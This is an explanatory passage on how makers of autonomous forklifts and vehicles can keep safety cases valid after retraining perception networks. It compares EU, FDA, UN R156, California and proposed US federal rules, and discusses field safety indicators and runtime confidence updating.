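Suppose the maker retrains the network after the fleet has run for 3 million hours without a dangerous miss. Those hours still count in full as evidence for the brakes and the laser scanner, which haven't changed. They also show how often the trucks meet people and in what light. But they support the detection claim only as far as the maker can show that the new network is no worse than the old one.

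An assessor might be 95% confident that the old network met its limit and 90% confident that retraining did not make it worse. In the least favourable case the two doubts don't overlap, so the assessor can be at least 85% confident in the new network:

1 − (0.05 + 0.10) = 0.85

If the maker releases five such updates and gathers no other evidence, the guaranteed figure falls to 45%.

The maker can reduce this doubt by running the new network on the fleet's recordings of past encounters and counting its misses. At ten seconds each, 30,000 encounters make about 83 hours of video, enough to test a limit of one miss in 10,000. If the maker had stored all 3 million encounters, it could in principle test the new network on all of them.

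Such a replay is convincing only if the maker has not trained the new network on those recordings or used them repeatedly to choose between candidates. If the trucks saved images only when the old network detected somebody, the recordings leave out the people it missed, and both networks look better than they are. The recordings also show what happened while the old network controlled the truck. A network that brakes later would bring the truck closer to the person, so the camera would record different images.

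The maker can cover some of these gaps by running the new network silently on the trucks while the old one still controls the brakes. A fleet of 100 trucks meets about 33,000 people a month, and staff could review every encounter where the networks disagree. They would also have to sample encounters where neither network detected anyone.

### When the law requires a new assessment

Under the EU Machinery Regulation, a product needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a physical or digital change, made after the machine is sold, that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. Dealing with that risk must also require either new guards or protective devices that alter the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties.

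This definition works much better for a warehouse that fits a taller mast to its forklift than for a maker that retrains a network. A maker that planned from the start to retrain can argue that its updates are never substantial modifications. An unplanned update that makes the network miss more people would also fall outside the definition if more training could fix it. Every new truck must still meet the safety requirements in Annex III. If a notified body has examined the type, the maker must also report changes that may affect conformity and obtain additional approval for them.

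The AI Act's definition fits software better. A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first conformity assessment and it affects compliance with the high-risk requirements, or if it alters the system's intended purpose. Changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. Since the Digital Omnibus, this rule does not apply directly to machinery, but the Commission could include a similar one in its delegated act.

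American medical device law has the most developed rules for planned changes. In December 2022, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. For example, the maker of software that detects tumours might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. Its plan would describe the changes, assess their risks, and set out how the maker will collect data and retrain and test the model. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release updates without applying again, provided they follow the plan and pass the agreed tests.

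Such a plan is in effect a safety case for the update process, whose top claim is that any version that passes the agreed tests is acceptably safe. That claim is only as reliable as the tests. If they measure only average accuracy, the FDA may have pre-approved an update that misses tumours the old version found.

UN Regulation No. 156 has governed software updates for road vehicles since 2021. The manufacturer must run an update management system, which an approval authority certifies for three years at a time. Before each update, the manufacturer determines whether it affects any approved system. If it does, the manufacturer may need the authority to extend the approval. If installation fails, the vehicle must be able to return to its previous software or reach a safe state. These rules give good control over which software version each vehicle carries, but they include no method for showing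 that a retrained network is as safe as the one it replaces.

### California's seven changes and the federal bill

California regulates changes to how a vehicle operates more closely than changes to its software. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to amend its deployment permit before it does any of the following:

- changes the level of automation
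- adds a type of road
- raises the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour
- adds a geographic area
- removes a restriction, such as one on driving in fog
- adds a make or model of vehicle
- changes the days or hours of operation

The company must submit an updated safety case with each amendment and drive another 25,000 test miles, or 250,000 for heavy trucks. It can't make the change until the department approves it. The law firm Covington therefore advises companies to allow time for regulatory approval when they plan technical or operational changes.

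Retraining the network is not on the list. A robotaxi company may therefore not need an amendment to replace its entire perception network if the operating conditions stay the same, though it needs one to run for an extra hour each night. This makes some sense, because an extra hour after dark can change the risk more than a minor software fix, but a new perception network can change it more than either. The department has other powers, such as requesting information and restricting a permit, though it would usually use them after learning of a problem.

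The California DMV expects safety cases to change. It removed the word "completed" from its definition of a safety case because, as its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains, manufacturers must refine the document throughout the driving system's life.

The federal SELF DRIVE bill would go further on paper by requiring a safety case for "each ADS version" (ADS stands for automated driving system). *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a replacement text dated 8 February, keeps this wording. Neither text defines "version". If every software patch counts, a manufacturer might need dozens of safety cases a year and would probably copy most of each one from the last. If only major releases count, the manufacturer can influence how often it must write a safety case by choosing which releases to call major.

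The replacement text also makes the most relevant contents of a safety case optional. The case *may* explain how the manufacturer checks updates before release, returns to an older version, monitors safety in use and investigates near misses. A manufacturer could therefore write a safety case for every version without explaining how it controls the change from one to the next.

Neither text was close to becoming law in mid-June. Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, report that the responsible House committee had not reached bipartisan agreement on the bill. The truck framework they describe had passed only another committee, by 62 votes to 2, and not the full House as their title suggests. The framework would require a safety case showing that an automated truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver.

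The table compares how each regime would treat a network that its maker retrains for the same use.

| Regime | Treatment of the retrained network |
|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Usually no new assessment if the maker planned it, but a notified body that examined the type may have to approve it |
| AI Act, where it applies directly | New assessment if the change was unplanned and affects compliance |
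| FDA | No new application if an authorised plan covers it |
| UN Regulation No. 156 | The manufacturer checks the effect on approved systems and may need an extension |
| California | No permit amendment for retraining alone |
| SELF DRIVE bill | A new safety case if it counts as a new version, without prior approval |

### From five missed images to a revised case

The maker couldn't detect dimmer lamps in a warehouse by following any of these rules, and would need field measurements instead. A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a field measurement tied to one claim in the safety case, with a threshold that shows when the claim no longer holds. An ordinary performance figure, such as the share of people detected, becomes an SPI only when somebody links it to a claim and sets such a threshold.

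Locherer and colleagues give the example of a person detector that misses somebody in five successive images. For the forklift, the process could run as follows:

1. The maker states the claim. Within four metres, the camera system never loses a person for five images in a row.
2. The maker justifies the threshold. The braking calculation has to leave room for the metre that the truck can travel during five images.
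3. The truck detects five misses in a row, raises an alarm and saves the images.
4. Engineers look for the cause. They might find that the warehouse has issued dark uniforms, which hardly appear in the training images.
5. The maker corrects the system and the safety case. It could lower the truck's speed that day, retrain the network later, and add dark clothing to the test requirements. It also checks whether other claims relied on the same images.

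The third step is the hardest, because a network that misses a person doesn't record the miss. Something else has to detect it, such as a laser scanner, a member of staff reviewing recordings, or software that infers a gap when the network detects a person, loses them and detects them again. This software would miss anyone the network never detected.

One alarm disproves the claim in this example, but many claims concern rates and need a different threshold. Suppose the maker argues that the network misses a person in 5% of images and that the misses are independent. If each encounter produces 100 images, a run of five misses would occur about once in 35,000 encounters. A fleet of 100 trucks would have about 11 such runs a year, or about one a month. If the maker's assumptions were correct, the fleet would reach a threshold of four runs in a month by chance about once in five years. If it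 reached that threshold every month, the misses would have to be more frequent than the maker claimed or tend to occur together.

The choice of indicators also matters, because accident counts show a problem only after somebody is hurt, while runs of missed images, needless stops and hours spent in poor light give earlier warning. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, mention two other approaches that would help here. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy search the argument for events that would challenge each claim, then monitor for those events. Ratiu and colleagues add indicators for monitoring the other indicators, which could reveal, for example, that staff had stopped reviewing recordings.

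### Updating confidence while the system runs

Herd and Heinemann also propose a way to turn these measurements into a running estimate of confidence. They use subjective logic and calculate its three components from *r* successes and *s* failures:

belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)

disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

Their example is a network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests before use, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. They then add some uncertainty by hand, because the test data might not be good enough.

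During operation, a monitor examines ten images at a time and counts a failure whenever the network misses at least half the cones within a set distance. If there are no failures, the method merges the new results with the old opinion, which raises belief and lowers uncertainty. If there are failures, it also immediately moves some belief to disbelief as a penalty.

The penalty deliberately departs from ordinary statistics, where adding nine successes and one failure to the 2,440 earlier results would barely change belief in the claim. Herd and Heinemann want a failure to have a visible effect at once, since it may mean that the claim is no longer true.

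They tested the method in a driving simulator. When the network missed several cones, probably because they hid one another, belief in the claim fell and then recovered slowly. Belief rose during a stretch without failures. Much of the uncertainty remained after a short night drive, which produced too little evidence. The method behaved as its designers intended, but they did not check whether the confidence figures matched the real risk or whether a warning would have prevented an accident.

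The simulator also gave the monitor the true position of every cone, which no warehouse can do, so the monitor could detect every cone the network missed. Herd and Heinemann acknowledge that the method depends on accurate data and well-chosen thresholds. The method also assumes that each group of ten images is independent of the next, although a hidden cone could easily cause failures in several groups in a row.

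The calculation would cause trouble on a forklift because the monitor counts an image with no cones in it as a success. A forklift that takes ten images a second and has one person in view for ten seconds each hour records 36,000 images an hour, of which only 100 contain a person. If images without people counted as successes, a network that never detected anybody would still succeed in 99.7% of images. The maker should count only images in which somebody is present.

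The penalty also depends on how the maker groups the images. One failure among ten images gives a disbelief of 1/12, or about 8%, while one failure among 100 gives about 1%. Since the penalty is proportional to the disbelief, the maker could reduce it by choosing larger groups. The result is useful as a warning, but an assessor shouldn't read it as the probability that the truck is safe.

Someone also has to decide what happens when confidence falls. Herd and Heinemann suggest extra human supervision, restrictions on use or targeted retraining. To prevent constant switching, they would let the maker act only when the fall persists for a set time. Waiting is reasonable for retraining, but a forklift should slow down at once if it loses track of a person.

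### Products built on a general-purpose model

Some makers buy a general-purpose AI model from another company instead of training their own. A forklift might take spoken orders through a language model that runs on the supplier's computers, and an AI note-taking tool for doctors might use the same model. The supplier knows little about either product and may replace the model on its own schedule.

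The maker then has trouble with both the version claim and the evidence. If the supplier updates the model without changing its name, the forklift's maker may be using a version it has never tested. The supplier's published scores may cover mathematics and programming but not whether the model understands "stop" over the noise of a conveyor belt. The AI Act requires suppliers of general-purpose models to tell companies that build on them about the models' capabilities and limits. But it also protects trade secrets, and a general description can't replace tests in the warehouse.

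In its contract, the maker can insist on a fixed version, notice before any change and enough time to test the replacement. This works until the supplier retires the old version, which a small forklift company has little power to prevent. The maker could instead use a model whose numerical settings the developer has published, and store its own copy. Nobody could then change the model without the maker's knowledge, though the maker would still know little about how the developer trained it.

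The safest design gives such a model no control over a safety function. The language model could turn "take this to bay four" into a destination, while a separate system decides whether the truck may move and stops it for people. The safety case would have to show that no output from the language model can disable the stop or raise the speed limit. That claim stays true when the supplier changes the model, because it doesn't depend on what the model does.

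Containment of this kind doesn't work for the note-taking tool, so its maker has to test each new version on recorded consultations and count serious omissions, including any the previous version did not make. If the supplier allows less time than this takes, the maker should withdraw the tool until the tests are finished.

### Where the feedback fails

Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies on monitoring and auditing machine learning in use. Many propose a design or prototype, but fewer test one in realistic operation. The mechanisms rarely connect what happens in use to the people who should respond and the records that should be updated. The reviewers initially had low agreement on which full papers to include, so the selection involved much judgement. Still, their finding suggests that few companies have a tested process for revising a safety case after an alarm.

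Near misses that nobody records leave the indicator at zero, so the maker's confidence rises when it should fall. Staff are unlikely to report such events if reporting takes time or they expect to be blamed. California asks permit applicants for records of certain braking events, which can reveal close calls without an accident report. But a forklift that never detected the worker would not have braked, leaving no such record, so its maker needs a second sensor or a simple way for staff to report what they saw.

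The maker may not get the data even if the truck records it. Locherer and colleagues note that monitoring affects a maker's customers and may not always be possible or desirable. Video of workers is sensitive, and in Germany a works council has a say over equipment that can monitor employees. The truck could analyse images on board and send only counts, but engineers can't find the cause of a miss from a count. If only well-run warehouses agree to share their data, the fleet will appear to perform better than it does.

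Frequent updates limit what the maker can learn about any one version. If it releases a new network every month, each version completes about 33,000 encounters across the maker's 100 trucks. That is enough to support a limit of one miss in 10,000 encounters, but a limit of one in a million would need 3 million encounters on the same version. For the stricter limit, the maker would have to rely on replayed recordings or on an argument about the update process.

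Official review is even slower. California allows its department 30 business days to decide whether an application is complete and another 30 to request corrections. Automated checks can block an update that fails a test or lacks a record of its training data, but they can't determine whether the test still represents conditions in the warehouse.

Delaying every update may leave a known fault in use. California forbids privately owned vehicles to drive themselves on public roads until they have received the safety updates that the manufacturer has validated and released. For an urgent fault, the forklift's maker could first lower the truck's speed or close an aisle, which needs little new evidence, and then take the time to test a new network. It could install that network on a few trucks first and keep the old version ready. Ten trucks would meet only about 3,300 people in a month, so the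 trial could reveal a serious regression but would probably miss a rare one.
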